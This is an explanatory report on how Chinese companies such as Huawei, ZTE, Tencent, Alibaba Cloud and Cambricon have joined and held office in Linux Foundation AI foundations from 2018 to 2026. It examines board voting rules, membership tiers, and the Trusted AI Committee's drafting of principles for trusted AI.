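# Chinese technology firms in open-source AI foundations

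## How open-source AI foundations work and what a seat in one can do

Open-source AI foundations are non-profit bodies that look after AI software which many companies build and use together. Several of the most important are part of the Linux Foundation, a US organisation that began with the Linux operating system and now hosts many kinds of projects. Companies from the United States, China and elsewhere pay to join, vote on how to spend the pooled money and, in some committees, write guidance on trustworthy AI. Chinese and Western firms might therefore be able to use the foundations to agree on technical safety practices while their governments are at odds, though this would be harder than the foundations' current work. Whether they could do so depends first on what a seat allows a member to do.

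### Projects and foundations

An open-source project is code under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share it. Anyone may also propose changes to the shared version, and a maintainer, who has the authority to accept them, merges or rejects each one. None of this requires a foundation, and many projects never join one.

Foundations become useful when competitors depend on the same code. If a single company owns the project's name, its web domain and the power to appoint maintainers, every rival that builds on the code depends on that company's goodwill. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, was in this position. Meta's researchers started it in 2016, and thousands of contributors had built more than 150,000 projects on it by the time Meta moved it into a new foundation. Meta gave continuity as its reason in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate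 Progress in AI Research* (2022), saying that a diverse board would make decisions in the open for years to come. According to Meta, the first board would include representatives of Meta, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, while the people who write the code would still decide releases, features and technical direction.

Foundations also take on dull administrative work that engineers are glad to hand over. For 2022, the Linux Foundation counted more than 100 hosted foundations, over 900 projects, more than 1,000 trademark files and over $250 million raised by its communities.

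LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's general home for AI and data projects, began in March 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation followed in 2022 and now also hosts other software for training and running models. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), formed in December 2025, oversees standards and tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to connect to outside tools and data. The AAIF had 190 member organisations by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

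The Linux Foundation's *The LF Deep Learning Foundation Charter* (2018) and *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which has the PyTorch Foundation's January 2026 charter attached, both use the term "directed fund" for these foundations. A directed fund is a pot of money with its own members and board inside the parent organisation. The Linux Foundation holds the money and has final authority over its use. It takes 9% of the first million dollars a fund receives each year, and 6% of the rest, for administration. It must also approve the fund's policies and any change to its charter, and either it or its company LF Projects, LLC holds the trademarks. So although the funds are called foundations and may be neutral among their members, they are not independent of the Linux Foundation, which is an Oregon corporation under American law.

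### What the dues buy

A company must join the Linux Foundation and then pay separate dues to each fund it joins. The dues below are annual rates for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. They come from the PyTorch agreement, the LF AI & Data Foundation's *Join LF AI & Data* page and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. The seat rules for LF AI & Data come from its 2018 charter.

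| | LF AI & Data | PyTorch Foundation | AAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | Premier: $150,000 | Platinum: $350,000, for at least two years | Platinum: $350,000, eight places, none open |
| Middle tier | None | Gold: $150,000 | Gold: $200,000 |
| Lower tier, by headcount | General: $10,000–$40,000 | Silver: $5,000–$75,000 | Silver: $5,000–$75,000 |
| Approved non-profits | Free | Free | Free |
| Board seats for top tier | One each | One each | One each |
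| Board seats for other paying members | One per ten General members, minimum one, maximum three | One per three Gold members; one per ten Silver members, maximum three; minimum one for each tier | Gold members share an elected seat; Silver members have none |

These fees are small for a large technology company, and they don't depend on nationality. When a company joins matters more. The PyTorch Foundation's top tier once cost $150,000 and now costs $350,000. At the AAIF, the eight founding members took all the guaranteed seats, so companies that joined later, as Huawei did in February 2026, could buy only Gold membership and compete for a shared seat. At the PyTorch Foundation, Gold members nominate candidates for the board, but the sitting board chooses among them.

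Under both charters, a corporate group can appoint or nominate only one board representative, however many of its subsidiaries join. LF AI & Data's 2018 charter allows the group a second representative if one of its employees chairs the technical council.

Even fewer companies can compete for the chair, because only Premier members may nominate candidates for chair or treasurer, according to the election rules of the LF AI & Data Foundation (2024). The term is one year. A Huawei employee was chair in May 2026, according to the foundation's *Governing Board* page. The role carries limited power. The chair runs meetings, handles day-to-day decisions, submits the minutes and may refer a tied vote to the Linux Foundation, but has only one vote, like everyone else on the board.

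### Board, technical council and maintainers

The charters ask boards to seek consensus first and vote only when necessary. No company has a veto over ordinary business. On a board of 20 representatives, a quorum is half the board, or ten, at LF AI & Data and a majority, or eleven, at the PyTorch Foundation. At either foundation, six votes can carry a motion if only a quorum attends. A motion voted on by email needs eleven votes at either one. Amending the charter requires two-thirds of the whole board, or fourteen votes, plus the Linux Foundation's consent.

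Company representatives at the PyTorch Foundation have had one vote each only since September 2025. Under the Linux Foundation's earlier text, *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025), Meta had 1.2 times as many votes as all other company representatives together in the year from September 2022, or about 55% of the total. In the year from September 2024 it had 0.8 times as many, or about 44%. A founding company can therefore keep control of the board for some time after handing over a project.

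The governing board approves the budget, controls membership business and names, elects officers, sets policy and creates committees. LF AI & Data's board can also set up conformance programmes, in which a product must meet a project's requirements to carry the project's mark. Board meetings are private unless the board votes to open them, which makes it harder to learn afterwards who argued for what.

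A second body, the Technical Advisory Council (TAC), coordinates the hosted projects and recommends where to spend money. It also drafts the rules for admitting projects and moving them up from one stage to the next, which the board must approve. Each top-tier member and each project of sufficient standing appoints one voter to the TAC. A new project gains that standing by a two-thirds vote of the TAC, with the agreement of the board and the project itself. Gold members of the PyTorch Foundation share additional TAC seats. The TAC's chair sits on the board.

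Neither body decides what code goes in. The PyTorch Foundation's charter bars its board from the technical management of projects, including contribution rules, licences and the appointment of maintainers. The one exception is that four-fifths of the board, or 16 members of a board of 20, can remove PyTorch's lead core maintainer. Engineers make the other technical decisions. Module maintainers look after parts of the code, core maintainers can overrule them, and the lead core maintainer settles what the others cannot. PyTorch's governance rules reserve these roles for individuals, not companies, so that nobody can "buy their way into" technical guidance, and a company cannot buy a board seat to steer the project.

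Engineers on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) follow the same approach. Under MCP's governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and only they may propose changes to the rules themselves. A rule change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers, currently a group of eight, and from LF Projects, LLC.

The PyTorch Foundation advertises membership partly as a way to "influence technical priorities, approaches, and code", which is in tension with the promise that no one can buy influence. Both can be roughly true, because a paid seat on the TAC brings early knowledge and a say in where resources go, while maintainers decide what code is merged. But maintainers have employers, and according to the documentation for PyTorch 2.1, released a year after the move to the foundation, the final step of committing code still ran through Facebook's own systems, so only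 Facebook employees could trigger it. A company that wants to shape the software does better to employ good engineers who contribute for years than to buy a higher membership tier.

### One safety rule, step by step

Suppose a member of LF AI & Data wants every AI model the foundation hosts to come with published results from a fixed set of safety tests.

The idea would probably start in a committee. On LF AI & Data bodies other than the board, the TAC and the outreach committee, each member company has one vote if its representative has attended at least three of the last four meetings. A start-up paying the lowest rate has the same vote as Huawei or IBM would. The committee can agree on a text and publish it as advice, but it reports to the board and has no authority over any project.

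For the text to become a condition, the TAC would have to write it into the rules for hosted projects. The obvious place is the LF AI & Data Foundation's onboarding checklist, which already includes an approved open-source licence and a written mission, plus a technical steering committee for projects that want to graduate to the senior stage. The TAC could add published test results to the checklist by a simple majority. Even without a written rule, a little over a third of the voters could deny full standing to any model submitted without results, because granting it takes a two-thirds vote.

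The board would then approve the rule or drop it. It could also support the rule by paying for the testing or by making use of a trademark conditional on passing. A bloc of Chinese firms, or of American ones, could stop the rule only if it held about half the votes. The Linux Foundation could stop it alone, since policies need its approval.

Finally, the maintainers would have to run the tests and post the results. If they declined, their project might stay at a junior stage or lose the use of a mark. They could also leave, because the licence lets them continue the code elsewhere under a new name. The penalty is therefore a loss of standing and support, which may matter little to a popular project.

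The bigger weakness is that a rule for hosted projects doesn't cover models that a member develops and releases by itself, so a company could vote for the tests and never run them on its own flagship model. Under the charters, members promise to comply with policies that the board adopts with notice, so in theory a board could try to address a safety policy to the member companies directly. It would need the Linux Foundation's consent and a great deal of goodwill, and a PyTorch Foundation member that disliked the policy could withdraw on ten business days' notice, owing only its unpaid fees.

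At the AAIF, the same proposal would go through a shorter process with fewer voters. The foundation hosts protocols and agent tools, so the rule would concern security tests for those. In early 2026, its board chair, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that seven working groups, including one on security and privacy and one on governance and risk, are open to every tier and send proposals upward (Nalley, 2026). A Technical Committee with one representative from each of the eight Platinum members then sets the requirements for new projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a project needs a majority of the committee, or five votes, before it goes to the board. A Gold member such as Huawei could help write the rule but would have no vote on the committee that adopts it. A change to MCP itself would go to the core maintainers, regardless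 of what the members wanted.

### The claim and how to test it

The hopeful view is that foundations may outlast political quarrels because their work is technical, public and commercially useful. Engineers can agree on the format of a test report without their governments agreeing on anything. The code is already public, so a company reveals little by discussing it with a rival. Firms also stay because they need the software, which is a steadier motive than diplomatic goodwill. The rules help somewhat, since both charters let a board exclude members only on reasonable criteria that it applies to everyone alike. It's FOSS reported that at the AAIF's launch the Linux Foundation spoke of the "transparency and stability that only open governance provides". That was a promoter's claim about software projects and had no bearing on relations between China and the United States.

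There is an obvious reply. The qualities that keep a foundation out of trouble may also keep it away from anything that matters for safety. A body can last for decades, with Chinese and American names on its board throughout, and never produce a rule that changes how anyone builds AI. Long life and useful norms need separate evidence, and for norms there are four things to look for:

1. Someone wrote the norm down, in terms specific enough that two readers would agree on what it asks. "Models should be safe" fails; "publish the results of these tests with each release" passes.
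2. Firms from both countries took part. Paying dues does not count for much here. Drafting, reviewing, voting or adopting the text does, and the record should show who did it.
3. An outsider can check compliance. Published test results meet this standard, whereas a company's assurance that it has an internal review process does not.
4. Conduct changed. Some firm did a thing because of the norm that it was not already doing, or stopped doing something. This is the hardest to show, since companies like to sign up to what they do anyway.

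A norm that passes all four tests is fully a shared safety norm. If it passes only the first two, it is a joint document, which may still have some value as a start.

"Durable" then means that the norm, and the cooperation behind it, survives three kinds of change. The first is a change of law, such as new export controls on a member. The second is a change of members, when a leading company quits, drops to a cheaper tier or loses interest. The third is a change of staff, which affects board seats and maintainer roles differently. A board seat belongs to the company, so when an LF AI & Data officer leaves their employer, the foundation holds a new election for the rest of the term. But a maintainer's role in PyTorch or MCP belongs to the person, who keeps it after moving to another firm. A company can therefore keep its vote for years while losing the engineers who gave it influence over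 the code.

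## Who joined and who held office, 2018 to 2026

Of LF AI & Data's ten founding companies, only Huawei and ZTE still had representatives on its governing board in May 2026. Baidu and Tencent, the other Chinese founders, had left the board, as had non-Chinese founders such as AT&T and Nokia. Chinese companies have also joined the PyTorch Foundation since 2023 and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) since February 2026.

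Most joining dates are firm because the foundations announce new members. Leaving dates are much harder to establish because companies tend to leave without announcing it and the foundations overwrite their old board pages. The table covers companies with Chinese headquarters, origins or parents, plus Futurewei, Huawei's research affiliate in the United States. "Not known" means no public notice gives the membership tier.

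| Firm | Body | Tier | Dates | Offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | LF AI & Data | Premier | Founder, 2018; on the board in May 2026 | Board chair: Junping Du (elected November 2021 and November 2022), Zhipeng "Howard" Huang (by May 2026). Outreach chair: Jessica Kim (2019), Charlotte Hu (2022) |
| Huawei | PyTorch Foundation | Premier, since renamed Platinum | From October 2023 | Board seat: Fred Li |
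| Huawei | AAIF | Gold | From February 2026 | None known |
| Futurewei | LF AI & Data | General | From about 2023 | General members' representative and Generative AI Commons co-chair: Anni Lai |
| ZTE | LF AI & Data | Premier | Founder, 2018; on the board in May 2026 | Board chair: Wei Meng (elected June 2023) |
| Baidu | LF AI & Data | Premier in 2020 | Founder, 2018; off the board by late 2025 | None known |
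| Tencent | LF AI & Data | Premier in 2020 | Founder, 2018; off the board by late 2025 | Trusted AI Committee co-chair |
| DiDi | LF AI & Data | Not known | From August 2018 | None known |
| Zilliz | LF AI & Data | Premier in 2020, later General | Member by 2020 | Board chair, then General members' representative: Charles Xie |
| OPPO | LF AI & Data | Premier | From June 2021; off the board by late 2025 | Board seat |
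| Beijing Academy of AI | LF AI & Data | Associate | From late 2022 | None known |
| PrimiHub | LF AI & Data | General | From late 2022 | None known |
| 4Paradigm | LF AI & Data | Not known | In office from early 2023 | Outreach chair: Jerry Tan |
| TikTok | LF AI & Data | Not known | In office from February 2024 | Technical council chair: Vini Jaiswal |
| Ant Group | LF AI & Data | Not known | In office from March 2024 | Outreach chair: Richard Bian |
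| Ant Group | PyTorch Foundation | Gold | From September 2026 | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | PyTorch Foundation | Platinum | From May 2026 | Board seat: Junhua Wang. Technical council seat: Tao Ma |
| Cambricon | PyTorch Foundation | Platinum | From September 2026 | Board seat: Jin Wang |
| Lenovo | AAIF | Gold | From February 2026 | None known |
| Alibaba | AAIF | Gold | From August 2026 | None known |

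### LF AI & Data's founders and later members

Many of the founders worked in telecoms. The Linux Foundation's *LF Deep Learning Foundation Advances Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists them as Amdocs, AT&T, B.Yond, Baidu, Huawei, Nokia, Tech Mahindra, Tencent, Univa and ZTE. AT&T ran a network, and several of the others sold equipment or software to network operators, so Huawei and ZTE were among familiar customers and rivals. The foundation's main project was Acumos, a platform for finding and sharing AI models. The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi joined in August 2018, along with Ciena, Intel, Red Hat and the French operator Orange, which joined partly because it expected Acumos to speed up telecoms applications.

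By 2020 Chinese companies made up about half of the top tier. When IBM moved up to Premier that year, LF AI, as the foundation was then called, named ten Premier members: AT&T, Baidu, Ericsson, Huawei, IBM, Nokia, Tech Mahindra, Tencent, Zilliz and ZTE. Five were Chinese, counting Zilliz, a database start-up that began in Shanghai. Each Premier member had a board seat and a vote on every committee. The five Chinese companies together fell just short of the half of the votes needed to block an ordinary motion, because the General members' representative and the chair of the Technical Advisory Council (TAC) also had votes.

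The Chinese phone maker OPPO joined LF AI & Data as a Premier member and took a board seat in June 2021, when the foundation had 49 members (LF AI & Data, 2021). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, later joined as an Associate, the free tier for approved non-profits and government bodies (LF AI & Data, 2022). PrimiHub, a Beijing company that makes software for analysing data while keeping it private, joined as a General member at the same time.

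### The chairs

AT&T's Mazin Gilbert was the first chair, winning elections in April 2018 and March 2019. According to LF AI & Data's election history, Charles Xie, founder of the Chinese start-up Zilliz, won the next election on 20 April 2020. In May, LF AI (2020) announced the other officers, including Jonne Soininen of Nokia as treasurer and Jim Spohrer of IBM as TAC chair. Xie's term ran longer than the usual year because in February 2021 the board moved all elections to the autumn and kept the existing officers in place.

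Junping Du, who ran the open-source department of Huawei's cloud and AI business, won the chair on 17 November 2021 and again on 21 November 2022. Du had previously chaired Tencent's open-source alliance. According to LF AI & Data, Du also chaired the technical oversight committee of OpenAtom, a Chinese open-source foundation, while chairing the American foundation.

Sources differ on which position Wei Meng, ZTE's director of standards and open-source strategy, won in 2023. Gizmochina reported ZTE's announcement that Meng had become chair of LF AI & Data with more than half of the votes. eCommerceNews Asia's *ZTE's Meng Wei Elected Chairman of LF AI & Data* (15 June 2023) gives the same account. The foundation's election history, however, lists Meng as the winner of a vote on 2 June 2023 to represent the General members.

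ZTE's version is more likely to be right. Meng's election took place on the governing board's mailing list, which the foundation uses to elect chairs, whereas General members normally vote on their own list. The history appears to make a similar mistake about an August 2020 vote, which it labels an election for treasurer even though the vote took place on the General members' list and Soininen had been elected treasurer less than four months earlier. Meng's election came about halfway through Du's second term, which suggests that Du stepped down early. A change of employer would have forced a new election, but it is unclear whether that was the reason.

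The next chair on record after Meng is Brad Topol of IBM. All Things Open's *Brad Topol*, a 2025 conference biography, lists him as chair. So does LF AI & Data's undated *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff*, which lists Huang as an ordinary board member. That list must date from July 2025 or later, because it includes a representative who joined Databricks that month. By May 2026, the LF AI & Data Foundation's board page listed Huang as chair and Topol as an ordinary member. IBM Research's biography, *Brad Topol*, also calls Topol simply a "member". The chair therefore passed from IBM to Huawei between July 2025 and May 2026, but neither the exact date nor the vote seems to be public.

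Four of the six people known to have chaired the board worked for Chinese companies, and only they held the post from April 2020 until at least June 2023. A board with many Western members twice chose a Huawei employee as chair while Huawei was on the US Entity List. This is decent evidence that the Western members did not see a Chinese chair as a problem.

Winning an election is weak evidence that anyone badly wanted the office. These are volunteer posts, and nobody stood for treasurer in November 2021, so the foundation left that office vacant. Chinese companies may have won some elections simply because they had open-source managers with the time and willingness to run meetings.

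### Other offices, and the position of Futurewei

Most of the recent chairs of the outreach committee, which handles publicity and recruitment, have come from Chinese companies. Huawei's Jessica Kim won the post in September 2019. Charlotte Hu, who ran the community around Huawei's AI framework MindSpore, took over after IBM's Yiwen Li resigned at the end of 2021. Jerry Tan of the Chinese AI company 4Paradigm followed in early 2023, and Richard Bian of Ant Group won the election of March 2024. Red Hat's Cara Delia was listed as chair for 2025–26.

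According to LF AI & Data, Tan managed open source at Baidu for ten years and helped set up the original LF Deep Learning Foundation, then returned as an officer while working for another company. The foundation therefore kept, or at least regained, some of the experience that Baidu had brought to it, regardless of what happened to Baidu's own membership.

The TAC chair is a more substantial post because its holder also sits on the board. Vini Jaiswal of TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, won the election for it on 14 February 2024. LF AI & Data said that Jaiswal would work with the board and project maintainers to define technical priorities. The election does not prove that TikTok was paying dues, because projects as well as companies appoint TAC voters. Spohrer of IBM, for instance, won the same office in 2020 as the representative of ONNX, a project for moving AI models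 between frameworks. If Meng was still chair in March 2024, employees of Chinese-owned companies were leading the board, the TAC and the outreach committee at the same time.

Huawei's seats are harder to count because Futurewei joined LF AI & Data as a General member under its own name, in the third quarter of what was probably 2023. LF AI & Data later announced that Anni Lai, Futurewei's head of open-source operations, had become the General members' second representative on the board, and in the same notice welcomed Huawei's Fred Li to the board. By 2026 Huang held Huawei's seat and Lai still held hers.

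This appears to break the charter's rule of one board representative per corporate group, which makes an exception only for a TAC chair (Linux Foundation, 2018). IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat fit the exception because Topol represents IBM and Adam Miller of Red Hat chairs the TAC. The charter treats the outreach chair, Delia, as attending board meetings separately from the representatives. Huawei and Futurewei do not fit the exception because neither Huang nor Lai chairs the TAC.

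The foundation may have changed the rule since 2018, or it may consider Futurewei too separate to count as a related company. It has not publicly given either explanation. Futurewei pays its own dues and has its own representative, and the other General members presumably knew who owned it when Lai took the seat.

Lai also co-chairs the Generative AI Commons with IBM's Arnaud Le Hors. The group took over the work of the Trusted AI Committee. Her post is the closest to writing guidance on responsible AI of any that Huawei or Futurewei staff have held in these foundations.

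### What became of Baidu, Tencent and the rest

Baidu and Tencent were both Premier members in 2020. Neither is on the board lists from the second half of 2025 or May 2026. Since every Premier member has a board seat, they had almost certainly left the top tier by late 2025. They may have quit or moved down to General membership, which brings no seat of its own. No announcement or dated record of either change has come to light, so it could have happened at any point over about five years. OPPO has disappeared from the board in the same way.

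In the elections for 2022, Zilliz's Xie went from chair to representative of the General members. A Premier member can't hold that seat, so Zilliz must have moved down to General membership by then. But the company stayed active, and Xie won another term as representative a year later.

Non-Chinese members were even less likely to stay, so politics may not explain these exits. Of the five Chinese companies that LF AI named as Premier members in 2020, two were still on the board in May 2026. Of the five others, only IBM was, while AT&T, Ericsson, Nokia and Tech Mahindra had all gone. IBM had evidently left the top tier for a time, because LF AI & Data welcomed it as a new Premier member in the same notice as Futurewei. The foundation began with a telecoms project and then moved into general AI software, which probably explains more of the turnover than nationality does.

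The exits have also raised the Chinese share of the board, though no new Chinese company has joined. The list from the second half of 2025 has 11 names, including one each from Huawei, ZTE and Futurewei, or 27%. By May 2026, Intel's two representatives and those of Amazon Web Services and Neo4j had left, and Miller had joined. The same three companies then had three of the eight names, or 38%. If Delia attends as outreach chair without a vote, as the 2018 charter implies, they had three of the seven votes, or 43%.

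Under the 2018 voting rules, three votes on a board of seven or eight can block a two-thirds vote to amend the charter. Three votes can also carry an ordinary motion if only four members attend. Huawei, ZTE and Futurewei could therefore have more formal power over LF AI & Data than Chinese companies have in either of the other two foundations, provided that the May 2026 list is complete, the rules have not changed and the three vote together. Huawei and ZTE compete fiercely in network equipment, and no public record shows how any of the three voted.

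### The PyTorch Foundation

Chinese companies joined the PyTorch Foundation later. The founding board that Meta announced in 2022 was entirely American, and Huawei joined at the top tier on 17 October 2023. According to the PyTorch Foundation (2023), Huawei's board seat went to Fred Li, the head of open-source development for its computing products. For more than two years, Li was the only representative of a Chinese company on the board.

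Alibaba Cloud joined the PyTorch Foundation as a Platinum member in May 2026. The foundation named Junhua Wang, a vice president of the company, to its board and Tao Ma, a principal engineer, to its TAC. The foundation announced this membership again at a conference in Shanghai on 8 September, in the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). That day it also announced that Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had joined as a Platinum member and Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, as a Gold member. At list prices, the two-year minimum term commits Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon to $700,000 each, so they are paying much more for a seat than Huawei did in 2023.

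Ant has no board seat of its own. In October 2026 the Gold members' representative on the board was Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members* describes Ant as an affiliate of Alibaba. That affiliation would not stop Ant from taking a Gold seat if the board chose it, because the charter treats a member and its subsidiary as one only if the member owns more than half of the subsidiary, and Alibaba owns about a third of Ant.

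In October 2026 the PyTorch Foundation's board page listed 13 people. Li, Wang and Cambricon's Jin Wang were the three from Chinese companies, or 23%. The chair was Andrew Wafaa of the British chip designer Arm. The 2025 page also listed 13 people, but Li was the only one from a Chinese company, or 8%. Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon and the cloud company Nebius were new to the 2026 page, while Meta, Microsoft and Lightning AI were no longer listed.

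It would be surprising if Meta had given up its seat in the foundation it created, and its absence from the October page is not good evidence that it did, because the page omits at least two other companies that should be there. Lagonsin (2026), in *Shopify joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member*, reported in July that Shopify's Shuying Sun would sit on the board, but Sun is not on the page. The cloud company Nscale is also missing, although the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements* for 20 October include its Platinum membership alongside that of Nebius, which is on the page.

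A company can also be temporarily missing from a list like this because its representative has left and it hasn't yet chosen another. Neither Meta nor Microsoft appears to have announced a withdrawal. Both may well still be members with a right to a seat, but this is unconfirmed.

The gaps in the page change the arithmetic. Under the charter attached to the Linux Foundation's participation agreement, a board of 13 would work as follows:

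- An ordinary motion needs four votes if only a quorum of seven attends, so the three Chinese representatives would need one ally to pass it.
- A charter amendment needs nine votes. Five can block it, so the three would need two allies.
- Removing PyTorch's lead core maintainer needs 11 votes, and here the three could block the motion by themselves.

Adding Shopify and Nscale brings the board to 15 members and lowers the Chinese share to 20%. Removing the lead maintainer would then take 12 votes, and the three Chinese companies could no longer block this because the board would have 12 other members. Adding Meta and Microsoft as well brings the board to 17 and the Chinese share to 18%. A seat for Ant would restore the block on any board of up to 19 members, but the block would only protect the lead maintainer from dismissal and would not help anyone pass a safety rule.

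Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon all develop AI chips and compete with one another, so there is little reason to expect them to vote as a national bloc. They all want PyTorch to run well on hardware that Nvidia did not make. This is the question that matters most to them, and the American companies AMD, Google and Intel are natural allies on it because they want the same thing.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

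Chinese companies have the least formal power at the AAIF. None was among its founders in December 2025. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists the eight Platinum members, all American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Huawei and Lenovo were among 18 new Gold members that joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 24 February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The tier had 18 founding members, so about 36 companies could then compete for its shared seat. Alibaba became a Gold member that August, when the foundation's total membership reached 247 organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

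Chinese companies may have joined late because of timing more than policy, since the foundation grew out of protocols and tools that American companies had already written. Still, it is the foundation closest to current work on AI agents, where shared security rules would be most useful, and the one where no Chinese company has a guaranteed vote on the board.

### What members said they were joining for

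A list of members can't show whether a representative came to the meetings, changed anyone's mind or cared about safety. Baidu had a board seat in 2020, for example, but outsiders can't check what its representative did in private meetings. The companies' own statements give some idea of motive, but they are publicity.

Those statements are mostly about hardware and markets. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation to "fully unleash" the computing capabilities of Ascend, its line of AI chips. Cambricon's Elton Gong hoped that PyTorch would work as smoothly on a wider range of chips, and Alibaba Cloud offered its experience of running large systems on mixed hardware. When they took office, Du, Meng and Lai all spoke about collaboration and service to the open-source community, and none of them mentioned the risks of AI.

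There are partial exceptions. At the Shanghai conference in September 2026, Ant presented a way to run AI agents inside secure, isolated environments, which is a practical safety measure even if Ant's purpose was to sell reliable services. The phrase "ethical and responsible AI" appears in the notices for IBM in 2020 and OPPO in 2021, but it is part of a standard paragraph that the foundation used for Premier members generally. The clearest statement of interest came from Todd Moore of IBM, an American company, who praised the foundation in 2020 for advancing trustworthy AI.

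However, a company's silence in a press release is poor evidence that it was indifferent. The 2020 notice only lists Tencent among the Premier members, but a Tencent employee co-chaired the Trusted AI Committee.

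## What the Trusted AI Committee's minutes and texts show

The Trusted AI Committee is the main example of Chinese and Western companies working together on AI safety practices inside one of these foundations. LF AI & Data announced it in October 2019 and merged it into another group in February 2024. In between, its members wrote eight principles and promoted three IBM toolkits for testing AI systems. One of its first three chairs worked for Tencent. Unlike the governing boards, the committee kept a public log, so outsiders can follow part of its work and see who attended.

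### Aims and people

LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI Committee Established by LF AI Foundation* (2019) lists four aims:

1. Define policies, guidelines, tools and industry use cases for trusted AI.
2. Find open-source projects already working on the problem and bring them into the foundation.
3. Create a badge or certificate for projects that meet the guidelines.
4. Write down the basic concepts and standardise the vocabulary.

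For a shared safety norm the third aim matters most, because a badge is worthless without criteria that somebody can check.

LF AI & Data named a chair for each of three regions: Animesh Singh of IBM for North America, Souad Ouali of Orange for Europe and Jeff Cao of Tencent for Asia. Seven organisations took part at the start: Amdocs, AT&T, Ericsson, IBM, Orange, Tech Mahindra and Tencent, the only Chinese company among them. By about March 2020 the foundation also listed Wenjing Chu of Huawei's affiliate Futurewei as a participant, but Chu's name is not on any attendance list.

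According to the meeting log in LF AI & Data's *GAC Responsible AI Workstream*, the committee divided its work between two groups on 19 September 2019. Ouali would lead a principles group to read existing guidelines from companies, governments and professional bodies and draw up a common set. Romeo Kienzler of IBM Switzerland would lead a technical group, soon renamed the Use Cases group, to build working examples. Alka Roy of AT&T expected the technical group to try out the principles and report back so that the principles could be improved.

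The technical group first planned to connect the foundation's Acumos platform with Tencent's machine-learning project Angel and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which looks for bias. The plan would have been a good test of cooperation because a Tencent system would have run with an IBM tool in a public demonstration.

Tencent seemed willing. Cao offered a colleague, Fitz Wang, for the technical group, and another colleague, Han Xiao, told the committee in October that the two of them were trying to interest Tencent's developers and open-source office. But Wang is not on any attendance list, and the log has no mention of a finished demonstration with Angel. Kienzler's demonstration that November connected AI Fairness 360 to Apache NiFi, a tool for moving data between systems, and work the next April involved Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning systems.

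### From six principles to eight

The principles group started slowly. Two weeks after the September meeting, members were unsure who was running the group, because some of them had been left off the emails. In January 2020 the committee discussed a complaint that many organisations had published principles with too few practical examples.

*Proposed Approach to Workstream*, by Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning, might have answered the complaint. It set out six draft principles: reproducible, equitable, governable, private, secure and accountable. The slides are undated but are probably the "approach document" that the group recorded as finished in early April 2020.

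Saucedo wanted to use the principles when the foundation admitted a project or promoted it to a higher stage. Since people rarely agree on best practice, the assessment would look for bad practice. For example, a project would have a problem if its contributors:

- had not considered what happens when its main function gives wrong results;
- could not withdraw a faulty model from use without serious disruption;
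- had no way to encrypt machine-learning data in storage and in transit.

A project could still answer "no" if it gave a good reason or a plan to fix the problem. This is close to a usable norm, because two reviewers would probably reach similar answers about the same project.

According to the same slides, the foundation might not adopt it because some people feared that the principles would become a barrier to entry. To avoid this, Saucedo suggested that the principles could either focus on how a project was developed and maintained, or be more general and play no part in admission decisions. The foundation eventually chose something like the second option. The final principles were an invitation to projects and involved no assessment.

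The main Chinese contribution came on 29 April 2020, when Cao presented Tencent's principles to five others: Francois Jezequel of Orange, Susan Malaika of IBM, Roy, Saucedo and Ofer Hermoni, who had joined the committee from Amdocs. According to LF AI & Data's *Principles Working Group*, the group then "aligned Tencent principles with draft principles" and agreed to review the terms "private", "secure" and "govern". The minutes don't record what the group changed or who asked for the changes.

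Input from other companies came later. Orange was due to present its principles on 29 May, and in July the group added explainability in response to feedback from AT&T. After more drafting, the group took the text to the governing board in December. *LF AI & Data Announces Principles for Trusted AI* (Roy, 2021) credited eight people with the work: three from Orange, one from IBM, Cao from Tencent, Saucedo, Marta Ziosi of the non-profit AI for People, and Roy, who had by then left AT&T.

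The Technical Advisory Council (TAC), which included more Chinese companies, approved the principles. The council had 16 votes in November 2020, according to its minutes (LF AI & Data, 2020). Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zilliz and ZTE had one each, and Tencent's representative cast another for the Angel project. Chinese companies therefore had six of the 16 votes, enough to matter if any of them had disliked the text. It is unclear when the council approved the principles or how each member voted, and approving a finished set of principles takes much less effort than writing it.

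### How much of Tencent's text survived

Tencent's principles were about 18 months old when Cao presented them. Pony Ma, the company's founder, proposed the framework in late 2018 (World Economic Forum, 2019). Its English name, ARCC, stands for available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The slides for the April meeting, Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), describe each principle in enough detail to compare it with the final text.

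| Tencent's principle | What it covers | Closest match in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Fair algorithms, wide access to AI, human dignity | Equitability covers bias. No definition covers access or dignity |
| Reliable | Testing, protection from cyberattacks, privacy | Robustness, Security and Privacy |
| Comprehensible | Explanations, information for users, a right to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy | Explainability and Transparency. No definition covers challenges or remedies |
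| Controllable | Human control and responsibility, limits on use, precautions for very advanced AI | Accountability covers responsibility, and Security asks for a defined domain of use. No definition covers a person's ability to stop a system, or very advanced AI |

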